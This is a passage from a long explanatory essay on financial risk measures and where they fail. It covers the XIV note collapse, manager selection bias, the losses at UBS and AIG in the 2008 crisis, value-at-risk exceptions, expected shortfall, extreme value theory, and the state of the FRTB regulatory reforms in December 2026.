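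The loss was so large largely because such products have to buy futures when futures rise. Suppose a fund with $100 of assets is short $100 of futures. If futures rise by 30%, its assets fall to $70 while its short position grows to $130, so it must buy $60 of futures to make the two equal again. Funds that offered a multiple of the VIX's daily gains also had to buy when futures rose. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (BIS, 2018) describes how other traders anticipated these purchases and began bidding prices up at about 3:30 p.m., which forced the funds to buy still more. According to the investors' complaint, a 4% fall in the S&P 500 would normally raise these futures by 15–25%, but that day they nearly doubled.

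XIV's published value also gave investors no warning. The SEC (2021), the American securities regulator, found that an undisclosed automatic hold had frozen the futures index at times between 4 p.m. and 5:08 p.m., which kept that value too high. According to the complaint, investors bought more than $700 million of the notes in about an hour.

The fall in share prices that set this off was unremarkable. The BIS puts it at 3.8 standard deviations, and by Rahl's count the Dow moved by more than four standard deviations about once every seven months on average.

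### Selection without intent

Lo describes selling far out-of-the-money puts as a familiar trick of unscrupulous managers who want an impressive record quickly. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a newspaper report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Part of its success apparently came from selling such puts, and a Chicago museum lost nearly $43 million in the fund. Motives are harder to establish in real cases like this, because the manager may be deceiving clients or may sincerely believe in the strategy.

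*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* observes that managers can also expose clients to risks that variance doesn't reflect without aiming to manipulate anything. Merger arbitrage, a bet that announced takeovers will go through, produces returns like those from selling puts. So did the super-senior mortgage securities that banks held before 2008.

Suppose a pension fund ranks 100 managers by their Sharpe ratios over five years, and five of them are unwittingly running the monthly bet. If their losses are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the five has no loss on record. If all five are insuring against the same disaster, the chance is still 74%. Any of them without a loss will top the ranking, so the fund will then hire a manager who is insuring against disaster by choosing the best record. Jorion found the same bias when one covariance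 matrix is used both to choose positions and to measure their risk, though he studied pairs of bonds rather than whole strategies.

Selecting managers by their past results also exaggerates their skill. Lo calculates that if no manager has any skill, the best of five will show a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 on average, and the best of 30 will show 2.04. A client who picks a merely lucky manager can expect ordinary results afterwards, but if the manager's returns came from insuring others against disaster, the client takes on the risk of a disaster. Punishing dishonest managers would not prevent that.

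### Disclosure and longer records

Clients could ask to see a fund's positions, which would work for Capital Decimation Partners. A client could use the list of 2,300 puts to calculate how much the fund would lose in a crash, as long as they did that instead of computing a variance.

Lo invented a second fund to show that disclosing positions can fail to reveal risk. It holds only shares and cash, buying more of each share as the price falls and selling as it rises. In one stock, the fund held 7,057 shares at a price of $40 and 33,013 three weeks later at $36.50. These trades reproduce the returns from selling a put on ten million shares with a strike of $25, but anyone reading the weekly positions would probably think the manager was buying shares that looked underpriced. A client with 500 such lists would have to work out the trading rule, and then what it would do in a crash, to see the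 danger.

Disclosure also does not help if buyers ignore it. The prospectus for XIV, an exchange-traded note (ETN), warned that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero", yet investors held about $1.9 billion of the notes shortly before the collapse.

A longer record would eventually show the risk in these strategies, but it might have to be very long. The monthly bet has an even chance of a first loss within eleven and a half years, and a 95% chance within 50 years. Lo calculates that an analyst would need 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event with a 5% chance of occurring each year with a standard error of one percentage point.

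That is a strict standard, and a client may only want to know whether the bet makes money, which it does if the chance of a loss is below 1.96% a month. Twelve years and eight months without a loss would justify that conclusion at the usual 95% level. But even the profitable version of the bet, with a 0.5% chance of a loss each month, has only a 47% chance of going that long without one.

Pooling the records of many funds helps only if their disasters are independent. If a hundred funds would all fail in the same crash, five years of their records provide only five years of evidence about that crash, not 500. The risk can also change after the data are collected. The average number of VIX futures contracts outstanding rose from about 180,000 in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017, and Credit Suisse sold at least 4.2 million more XIV notes in the week before the collapse. Data from 2011 could hardly have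 shown what would happen when so many funds had to buy the same futures within a few minutes.

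## 2007 to 2009: risk models in the financial crisis

In the years before 2008, large banks kept the safest-looking slices of securities built from American mortgages. This was much like selling disaster insurance, though the banks mostly did not think of it that way. The slices paid a small, steady income and would lose money only if a great many mortgages failed together. Their prices hardly moved, so their measured variance was tiny. These slices became the largest single source of loss at the Swiss bank UBS, and guarantees on similar slices helped bring down American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers.

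### How risky mortgages produced a safe slice

A bank that pools mortgages can divide the income into slices, or tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first, and losses fall on the bottom one first. The maker of a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) buys lower-rated tranches of many mortgage securities, pools them and divides the pool into new tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis, explains why rating agencies gave most of the new tranches the top rating, AAA. The agencies believed that if one security in the pool failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time. The super-senior tranche ranked above even the other AAA tranches.

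Suppose a CDO holds ten equal securities, each with a 10% chance of failing completely, and the super-senior tranche loses money only if seven or more fail. The chance of a loss to that tranche is about 1 in 110,000 if failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if all ten always fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the correlation between failures.

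Analysts usually modelled this with a formula known as the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, it gives security i a score of

√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where M represents conditions that all the securities share, such as the housing market, and Zᵢ represents the luck of security i alone. All of these are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A security fails if its score is below −1.28, which happens 10% of the time. The number ρ is the correlation between any two scores.

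| Correlation ρ | Chance that the super-senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 160 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

Raising the correlation between borrowers from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a loss about 16 times as likely. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, writes that the rating agencies set their correlations too low because they based them on a period of rising house prices, when few borrowers defaulted together.

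Even the right correlation would not have been enough, because the copula also assumes that the scores are jointly normal. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a housing crash. Each security fails with probability 67% in a crash and 9.4% otherwise, and failures are independent once we know whether there is a crash. Each security still fails 10% of the time, and any two fail together as often as they do under the copula with a correlation of 0.1. The number of failures has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.2 in both models, so an analyst who looks only at means, variances and pairwise correlations can't tell them apart. But the super-senior tranche loses money 1 time in 170 in the crash model, compared with 1 in 2,600 under the copula.

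There were signs that the standard models had this problem. Jorion notes that they could not explain how company defaults clustered even before 2007.

### UBS

The CDO desk at UBS's investment bank built CDOs and sold the lower tranches to investors. The super-senior tranches yielded so little that they were hard to sell, so the desk kept them and bought others. By the eve of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's summary of its investigation, gives these details and confirms the causes of its losses that UBS had listed for shareholders in April 2008.

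UBS reported almost no risk on this position, for several reasons. According to Jorion, the bank modelled its AAA mortgage tranches as if they were AAA corporate bonds, whose prices move little. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a Risk.net article, notes that the bank's value at risk (VaR, the loss it should exceed only with a small stated probability) and its stress tests relied on data from five years of fairly steady growth. UBS had also insured some of the tranches, in many cases only against the first 2–4% of losses, and it left any position it considered hedged out of its reports to senior managers. The bank therefore treated the super-senior holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to its measured risk.

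UBS wrote down these $50 billion of holdings by $21.7 billion, or 43%. Insurance on the first 4% of a tranche's losses covers less than a tenth of a loss that size. By the middle of 2008, the bank's write-downs on all such American securities had reached $42.8 billion.

The AAA rating misled UBS because a CDO tranche fails differently from a corporate bond. In a falling market, losses can quickly wipe out the lower tranches, and every further loss then falls on the top one. UBS's auditors had pointed this out at a meeting of the bank's risk committee, but the Commission found no sign that anyone followed it up before the crisis. The bank had also considered harsher assumptions for its risk models and rejected them as unrealistic.

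VaR probably encouraged UBS to build the position, as well as failing to reveal it. UBS's board wanted the investment bank to grow quickly but take little risk, and it repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits, including for loans to heavily indebted companies. Super-senior tranches used almost none of the VaR limit, needed little capital and in most business lines faced no cap on their total size. Because each one earned so little, the desk had to hold a huge amount to make the trade worthwhile. MacRae and Watkins had warned that traders with a VaR limit would look for risks that VaR doesn't measure. At UBS this seems to have happened in good faith, since the Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks for their bonuses, and the managers were still adding to the position in the second quarter of 2007.

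The bank's emergency reserves had a similar weakness. In *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, Varma quotes the shareholder report on why the desk that managed the bank's cash replaced Japanese government bonds with American asset-backed securities. The American securities were highly rated, paid more and seemed easy to sell. UBS assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price, but it could not, and wrote them down by $1.99 billion.

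### AIG

AIG took a similar risk by selling guarantees. Its Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers the loss if a security fails. According to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015), AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of assets at the end of 2007. Most of these swaps caused little trouble. The damage came from $78 billion of swaps on CDOs that contained many mortgages.

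According to an earlier version of the paper (2014), an AIG unit designed its swaps so that its model showed no loss with 99.85% confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. That leaves a 0.15% chance of any loss. In the ten-security example, the copula gives a much lower figure at a correlation of 0.1 and a much higher one at 0.3, so a claim this precise needs a very reliable estimate of the correlation. In August 2007 the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that it was hard to imagine "losing one dollar in any of those transactions" (quoted by the Lowy Institute).

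AIG's reported losses then grew quickly. ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* records that AIG disclosed a $352 million unrealised loss in early November 2007. On 5 December Cassano put the figure at about $1.5 billion. A paper in the inquiry's files, *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), shows that one calculation behind this estimate included $4.3 billion of favourable adjustments. The loss for all of 2007 was $11.5 billion, and AIG lost another $28.6 billion on the swaps in 2008.

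These were mostly falls in market value rather than payments for failed securities, but they still cost AIG cash. Many of its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the insured CDOs lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. By Friday 12 September 2008 its trading partners had demanded $23.4 billion. On Monday the agencies downgraded the company, and the total rose to $32.0 billion, of which AIG had paid $19.6 billion. The government intervened the next day, and the aid available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion.

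Besides the trouble with its swaps, AIG lost at least $21 billion from lending out bonds that belonged to its life insurance companies. It had invested much of the cash it received for the bonds in mortgage securities. When borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash back, AIG couldn't raise it without selling those securities at a heavy loss.

Cassano (2010) told the inquiry that his remark about losses had referred to actual defaults, not market prices. He was wrong about defaults too, but less wrong than the 2008 losses suggest. By September 2014, the mortgage assets behind AIG's two bets had lost almost 4% of their principal. McDonald and Paulson expect the final figure to be higher and note that government support affected it. But AIG could have been nearly right about defaults and still gone bankrupt, just as Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed before its trades converged.

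The model's estimate was therefore of limited use even if it was accurate, because it left out the risk that mattered most. Opinio Juris' *Financial Instrument Equivalents That Don't Turn Out to Be Legal Equivalents* (2008) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AIG knew its models left out the danger from market prices and contract terms. The inquiry commission also found that the unit had made no provision for falls in value.

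### How often losses exceeded value at risk

Banks test a VaR model by counting exceptions, the days when they lose more than their VaR. A 99% model should produce two or three a year and a 95% model about 13. Jorion collected the counts that five banks reported.

| Bank | Confidence level | Expected in a year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
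| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

If UBS's model had been correct and exceptions had been independent, the chance of 29 or more exceptions in a year would have been about 1 in 10^21. Exceptions tend to cluster, and all of UBS's came in the second half of 2007, but a model that adapted to the new conditions would not have kept failing for six months. Jorion concludes that the bank's system was clearly flawed.

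In 2006 the five banks together had 5 exceptions, when they should have had about 35. In 2007 they had 83. Their models overstated the risk of ordinary losses shortly before understating it badly, so a supervisor who looked only at the 2006 counts would have judged the banks cautious.

Counting exceptions shows how often a bank's losses pass the limit but not how large they are. It also covers only the positions the bank puts into the model. The Risk.net article *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that in 2008 UBS stopped including its exposure to American mortgages in its daily VaR. Any later count of UBS's exceptions therefore leaves out the positions that had caused most of its losses.

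### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds, Global Equity Opportunities, had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Its finance chief, David Viniar, blamed "25-standard deviation moves" on several consecutive days. A commentator suggested that such moves should happen once in 100,000 years. But in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that under a normal distribution one should happen on one day in about 10^135 years, which they compared to winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

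The table gives the average wait for a daily loss of at least a given size. The figures for the normal distribution are from Dowd and colleagues, and those in the last column are for a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance.

| Size of daily loss | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
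| 10 standard deviations | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 20 standard deviations | 1.5 × 10^86 years | 150 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 300 years |

Dowd and colleagues dismissed the objection that real losses have fat tails, writing that the event would remain practically impossible even if fat tails made it 10^100 times as likely. That is true of their example but not of the tails that researchers have measured in markets. With a tail exponent of 3, such a day would occur on average once every three centuries, which is rare but not practically impossible.

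Fat tails alone do not explain several 25-standard-deviation losses in a row. The estimated standard deviation was probably also too low, as it seems to have been at LTCM. If the true figure was four times the estimate, a reported move of 25 standard deviations was really one of 6.25. A normal distribution would still produce such a loss only once in about 20 million years, but the Student t would produce one about every five years. If volatile days also tend to follow one another, several such losses in a single week are no longer hard to explain.

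Viniar's remark is therefore much better evidence about Goldman's model than about its luck. Taleb makes the same argument about LTCM in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose that before August 2007 someone saw only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the Goldman fund's returns followed the Student t distribution and not the normal. A single loss of 25 standard deviations should shift that person's odds to about 10^120 to 1 in favour of the Student t. Viniar's successor was still describing a move as one of twenty standard deviations in January 2015, after the Swiss franc's peg to the euro ended (Kay, 2015, *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*).

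### Data and distributions

In the Turner Review of March 2009, Britain's financial regulator criticised the models themselves, saying that VaR relied on short periods of observation and on the assumption that returns are normal. Jorion's figures support the complaint about short periods. The daily volatility of the S&P 500 share index averaged only 0.7% from 2004 to 2006, and a model that gave equal weight to each day of the past year was slow to reflect the rise in volatility in 2007.

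Replacing the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one would have done little to raise UBS's estimate of the risk in its super-senior holdings. An analyst would have multiplied the standard deviation by a larger number, but UBS's models assumed that the prices of these holdings would barely move. The standard deviation was therefore close to zero, and the estimated loss would still have been small.

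A longer record of prices would not have solved this either. Stulz points out that house prices had never fallen while so many securitised subprime mortgages were outstanding, so no historical data could show what would happen to the securities. But analysts could estimate the effect without using past prices of the securities. *In Modeling Risk, the Human Factor Was Left Out*, a newspaper article about a study by Federal Reserve economists, reports that Wall Street's models correctly showed that a 10–20% fall in house prices would endanger subprime securities. The analysts thought such a fall very unlikely because average American house prices had not dropped in decades. That was true only before adjusting for inflation, and some regions had seen large falls. Jorion cites work by Gunter Löffler showing that standard statistical models of house prices would have included the actual decline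 in their range of forecasts.

The history of house prices and the terms of the contracts contained the information needed to doubt the super-senior tranches, but a variance computed from the tranches' own prices could not include it.

### Incentives and short-term debt

Perhaps banks could have seen the danger but had no reason to look. According to Jorion, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued that large banks did not run meaningful stress tests because they expected the government to rescue them. The inquiry commission found a more direct conflict of interest at Citigroup, which paid the traders on its CDO desk for creating deals, regardless of later losses. An internal document warned that this gave the traders a reason to underprice the bank's guarantees.

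These guarantees, called liquidity puts, obliged Citigroup to buy certain short-term debt issued by CDOs if nobody else would. The bank judged the guarantees safe based on the quality of the underlying securities, and ignored the possibility that investors might stop buying such debt altogether. When they did in 2007, Citigroup had to take the debt onto its own books.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. UBS's managers seem to have believed in their positions, and Stulz notes that the top managers of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers held hundreds of millions of dollars of their own firms' shares. But incentives can matter even when people are sincere. If a position earns a bonus and the official risk measure shows no danger, few people have a reason to spend months questioning the measure.

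Some firms then failed because they had borrowed too much to absorb their losses. In their *Financial Crisis Primer* (2010), dissenting members of the inquiry commission argue that the crisis was at its core a panic, set off by highly correlated mortgage losses concentrated at large financial firms. AIG fits this account. McDonald and Paulson calculate that counting its swaps as assets bought with borrowed money raises its leverage from 11 to 17 times its capital. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the commission's majority put more weight on poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives. An ordinary insurer has to set aside reserves against the policies it sells, but AIG did not have to do this for its swaps.

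When a position's measured risk was lower, a firm could borrow more against it and had to hold less capital. A better risk measure could not have stopped a panic, but it might have left firms with smaller positions when the panic came. The two explanations, poor risk measurement and panic, therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### Jorion's defence of value at risk

Jorion, who had blamed LTCM's use of its covariance matrix, was less critical of VaR in 2009. He thought risk models failed in 2008 largely because the financial system changed. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September, regulators suddenly restricted short selling, which ruined many hedges, and losses spread through a network of debts that no single firm could see. No statistic estimated from earlier data would have captured these changes.

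That is persuasive for the autumn of 2008, but most of the failures described here came earlier. UBS had its 29 exceptions in 2007, and Jorion himself attributes its losses to bad modelling, including the comparison with corporate bonds. UBS made all $42.8 billion of its write-downs before Lehman's bankruptcy.

Jorion also argues that VaR measures ordinary fluctuations, so a bank's losses should exceed it regularly, and that critics are wrong to expect it to give a worst case. Losses above VaR can be a useful warning. In December 2006, Goldman noticed that its mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR for several days in a row. The firm investigated and cut its exposure, which Jorion credits with sparing it the worst of what followed. Goldman's losses exceeded its VaR on 10 days in 2007, against 13 expected, so not every bank's model performed badly that year.

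But this kind of warning depends on small losses arriving before the large one. The prices of the Goldman mortgage desk's positions had started to move, whereas UBS's super-senior tranches gave no such signal until the lower tranches were already in trouble, and by then the bank could not sell its super-senior holdings. Jorion recommends examining the positions directly and asking what would happen to them in a crisis, as a client could have done with the put options of Capital Decimation Partners. That is good advice, but UBS's stress tests failed because the bank chose scenarios that were too mild.

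## 1999 to 2026: the measures that replaced variance, and what they miss

UBS's value at risk (VaR) failed mainly because of the data and assumptions the bank put into it. VaR also has a fault that correct data cannot fix, which mathematicians had described years before the crisis. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for a good risk measure. The conditions are easiest to follow if the measure is thought of as the capital someone must set aside to make a position acceptable.

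- Monotonicity: a position that never does worse than another needs no more capital.
- Translation invariance: adding $10 in cash to a position reduces the capital it needs by $10.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles the capital.
- Subadditivity: two positions held together need no more capital than the two held separately.

A measure that meets all four conditions is called coherent. The standard deviation is not coherent, because it stays the same when cash is added to a position. It also fails monotonicity. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1% can never do worse than no ticket, but its standard deviation is about 10, compared with zero for no ticket. VaR calculated with the normal formula also fails monotonicity, since at the 95% level it gives the ticket a capital requirement of about 15.

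Positive homogeneity is the most debatable condition. A fund as large as Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) may lose more than twice as much when it has to sell twice as much. Many later theorists dropped the condition for this reason. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) surveys the theory that grew out of the 1999 paper.

### Two bonds

VaR calculated from the actual distribution meets every condition except subadditivity. Suppose each of two independent bonds loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Each bond alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because its chance of loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so together they have a 95% VaR of 100.

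A trader with a VaR limit could therefore buy any amount of one bond without reaching the limit, but would reach it by splitting the money between two bonds. UBS's traders were in a similar position with their super-senior mortgage tranches.

VaR violates subadditivity less often in ordinary markets. If two independent positions have the same power-law tail, a very large combined loss nearly always comes from just one of them, so it is about twice as likely as the same loss on one position. With a tail exponent of α, this makes the VaR of the pair about 2^(1/α) times that of one position. The factor is 1.26 at an exponent of 3, well below subadditivity's limit of 2, and it exceeds that limit only if the exponent is below 1. Loans and sold options are more of a problem, because their large losses can be just too rare to affect VaR.

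### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. At the 95% level, one bond's worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing. The average loss is

(4% × 100 + 1% × 0) / 5% = 80.

For both bonds together, the chance of losing 200 is 0.16%, and the other 4.84% of the worst cases lose 100. The average is

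(0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) / 5% = 103.2,

well below the 160 for the two bonds separately. A trader whose limit uses expected shortfall can no longer pile into one bond for free.

Embrechts and Wang call subadditivity the key property that separates coherent measures such as expected shortfall from VaR. Expected shortfall is subadditive because, over the worst 5% of cases for two positions combined, neither position's average loss can exceed its average over its own worst 5%. The combined average loss therefore can't exceed the sum of the two positions' separate worst-5% averages.

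### Expected shortfall and policies A and B

The table gives the average outcomes in the worst cases for two policies. Policy A has a steady gain of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. Policy B is noisy but harmless.

| Worst fraction of cases | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.96 | −3.7 |
| 1% | +0.90 | −4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −0.001 | −5.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.0 | −6.9 |
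| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1,000 | −8.9 |

At the levels banks use, expected shortfall ranks A as safer, just as variance does. The worst 1% of A's cases contain 9,999 gains of 1 for each loss of 1,000, so their average is still a gain. The ranking reverses only when the average is limited to about the worst 1 in 7,800 cases, and the average equals the full loss only at the worst one in a million.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that scenarios can generate every coherent measure, which helps explain this result. A scenario is a complete set of probabilities, and the measure is the worst average loss over some collection of scenarios. Expected shortfall at the 99% level uses every scenario that multiplies the probability of each outcome by no more than 100. The worst of these for policy A raises the chance of ruin from one in a million to one in 10,000, and A's average is still 0.90.

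A designer who cannot accept ruin could add a scenario in which ruin is certain. The measure would still be coherent, and A would need capital of 1,000, but the designer would have to think of the explosion first. Anyone using only A's record from before the ruin would calculate an expected shortfall of +1 at every confidence level.

Expected shortfall might have helped UBS, but only with a better model. In the ten-security example used earlier for mortgage tranches, the chance of a super-senior loss was 1 in 170 in the model with a housing crash and 1 in 2,600 under the Gaussian copula, which banks were using. Suppose any such loss would be $21.7 billion, the amount UBS wrote down on these holdings. The 99% VaR would be zero in both models, while the 99% expected shortfall would be $12.8 billion with the crash and $0.8 billion under the copula.

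### Extrapolating beyond the data

Because expected shortfall averages outcomes that mostly have not happened yet, an analyst needs some way to extrapolate from the large losses on record to larger ones. Extreme value theory offers one. Its usual method, peaks over threshold, discards all losses below a high threshold u and fits a curve to the rest. By a theorem from the 1970s, the same family of curves works for most common distributions if u is high enough, whatever the middle of the distribution looks like. Once a loss exceeds u, the chance that it does so by more than y is approximately

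(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, so an exponent of 3 corresponds to a ξ of one third. At ξ = 0 the curve becomes an exponential, which is also the limit for a normal distribution. A negative ξ means that losses have a maximum possible size, u − β/ξ.

If N of the n losses on record exceed u, the chance of exceeding some larger loss x is N/n times the expression above, with y = x − u. Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the VaR at level q:

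VaR = u + (β/ξ) × [((n/N) × (1 − q))^(−ξ) − 1].

Losses beyond the VaR follow a curve with the same ξ and a scale of β + ξ(VaR − u). The mean of such a curve is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

expected shortfall = VaR + (β + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ).

This holds for ξ below 1. At 1 or above, the expected shortfall is infinite.

Suppose an analyst has 2,500 daily returns, about ten years' worth, and 100 of them are losses of more than 2%. With u = 2% and β = 0.8%, the estimates depend on ξ as follows. A loss expected on one day in 10,000 occurs about once in 40 years, so the last two columns go well beyond the ten years of data.

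| ξ | Tail exponent | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall | 1-in-10,000 VaR | 1-in-10,000 expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.1% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 32.4% | 64.4% |

The 99% VaR hardly depends on ξ, but the rare-event figures depend on little else. Yet 100 losses do not determine ξ at all precisely. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√N, which is 0.13 here if ξ is one third. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.07 to 0.59, or from a tail exponent of 14 to one of 1.7. (The table exaggerates the spread a little, because a fit with a higher ξ would usually have a lower β.)

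The estimate also depends on the threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer losses to work with, and having 25 instead of 100 doubles the standard error. A lower threshold includes ordinary bad days, which may follow a different curve and make the tail look much thinner than it is, as happened in Weron's simulations.

In an article for VoxEU, the economist Jon Danielsson tested extreme value theory on the S&P 500's daily returns since 1928. A $1,000 portfolio lost an average of $47 on the worst day of the year. A normal distribution put that loss at $26, and extreme value theory came much closer to the actual figure. But he warns that the theory's strong assumptions probably do not hold in practice and that its settings are hard to choose. He still calls it "the only game in town" for a purely statistical forecast of extreme losses, though he would rather study how people in the financial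 system create risk.

The method also assumes that future losses will come from the same distribution as past ones. LTCM's risk estimate depended heavily on the period the data came from, and extreme value theory doesn't show which period to use. The theory is useless for policy A before ruin occurs, because all recorded outcomes are identical and there is no tail to extrapolate.

### What regulators changed

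Regulators first addressed the reliance on data from calm periods. In 2009 the Basel Committee introduced stressed VaR, for which a bank recalculates the VaR of its current portfolio using data from a year of severe losses. Banks had to hold capital against both the ordinary and the stressed figure. Stressed VaR would have been a real improvement at LTCM but less useful at UBS in 2006, because no earlier year contained a collapse of securitised subprime mortgages.

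A stress test does not need such a year. The tester chooses a scenario, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculates how much a bank would lose, without having to estimate how likely the scenario is. In 2009 American regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and regular tests followed. The tester can still choose scenarios that are too mild, as UBS had done.

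The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress test on 30 September, to make it more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board voted 6–1 to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. Outsiders will be able to object if a scenario is too mild, which nobody outside UBS could do in 2006. But banks that know the models can look for positions that lose little in the official scenario and a great deal in others, which would be the same selection bias that Jorion described at LTCM.

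The Basel Committee replaced VaR in a reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Banks that use their own models must now calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, for a period of market stress, instead of VaR at 99%. For a normal distribution the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall 2.34 standard deviations below the mean and VaR 2.33. For a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has fat tails, the figures are 2.91 and 2.62, so the switch raises the requirement by about 11%. Policy A still looks safer than B when measured by 97.5% expected shortfall.

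Other parts of the reform probably matter more. It bars banks from using their own models for securitisations, the kind of asset that did the most damage at UBS. For other assets, a bank may include a source of risk in its expected shortfall model only if it can show enough real prices for it over the past year. Otherwise it must hold capital against a stress scenario, because it cannot reliably estimate the tail from so few prices.

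### Where the reforms stand in December 2026

According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the Basel Committee adopted the reform in January 2016 and published the final version in January 2019. Its members agreed to apply it from January 2022, then postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Nearly four years later, the largest markets are still at different stages of applying it.

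- **European Union.** After two postponements, the rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission has adopted adjustments that will last three years from then. Banks whose requirements would rise can use a multiplier that offsets the increase. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the Commission was still working on its final reforms.
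- **United Kingdom.** The Commission expects the regulators' standard formula to apply from 2027 and banks' own models from 2028. Central Banking's *BoE delays implementing new market risk framework until 2028* reports that the Bank of England postponed the stricter rules for models by a year, after the US and the EU had stalled.
- **United States.** In March 2026 regulators withdrew a controversial proposal from 2023 and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December to expect a final vote that month.

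Even where the rules apply, few banks use expected shortfall models to calculate their capital. The alternative is the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula. UBS and Bank of Montreal, which are already under the rules, both chose it (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The Commission's adjustments make models easier to use, partly by requiring fewer observed prices, but the adjustments have done little to encourage banks in Europe to use them (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). Risk managers expect further changes to increase model use only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

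In the main part of the standardised approach, regulators set a weight for each kind of market move, based on how severe it could be in a crisis. The bank multiplies its exposures by these weights and combines the results using prescribed correlations and a square root. This is Markowitz's formula for the standard deviation of a portfolio, with larger inputs. Many banks therefore still use the algebra of variance, although the reform was meant to move them on from VaR.

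This is less damaging than it sounds, because the worst errors at LTCM and UBS came from the inputs. As safeguards, the bank also repeats the calculation with higher and lower correlations and uses the worst result, and it faces separate charges for defaults and for options that lose much more in a large move.

Banks currently add up their requirements for different asset classes, such as shares and interest rates, with no allowance for diversification between them. Wilkes reports that dealers want a new correlation parameter that would add this allowance. If two classes each require 100, the total is now 200. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to 148, and one of 0.7 to 184. The correlation between LTCM's positions was roughly 0.1 before the 1998 crisis and roughly 0.7 during it, so regulators would be unwise to base the parameter on data from calm years.

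### Limiting the exposure instead

Taleb doubts that any of these measures can be reliable far out in the tail. In the same 43 economic variables whose fourth moments he had measured, he found that extreme moves in one year did not predict extreme moves in the next, although the average size of ordinary moves did persist from year to year. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that a forecast of everyday volatility works without having any evidence that a forecast of disasters does.

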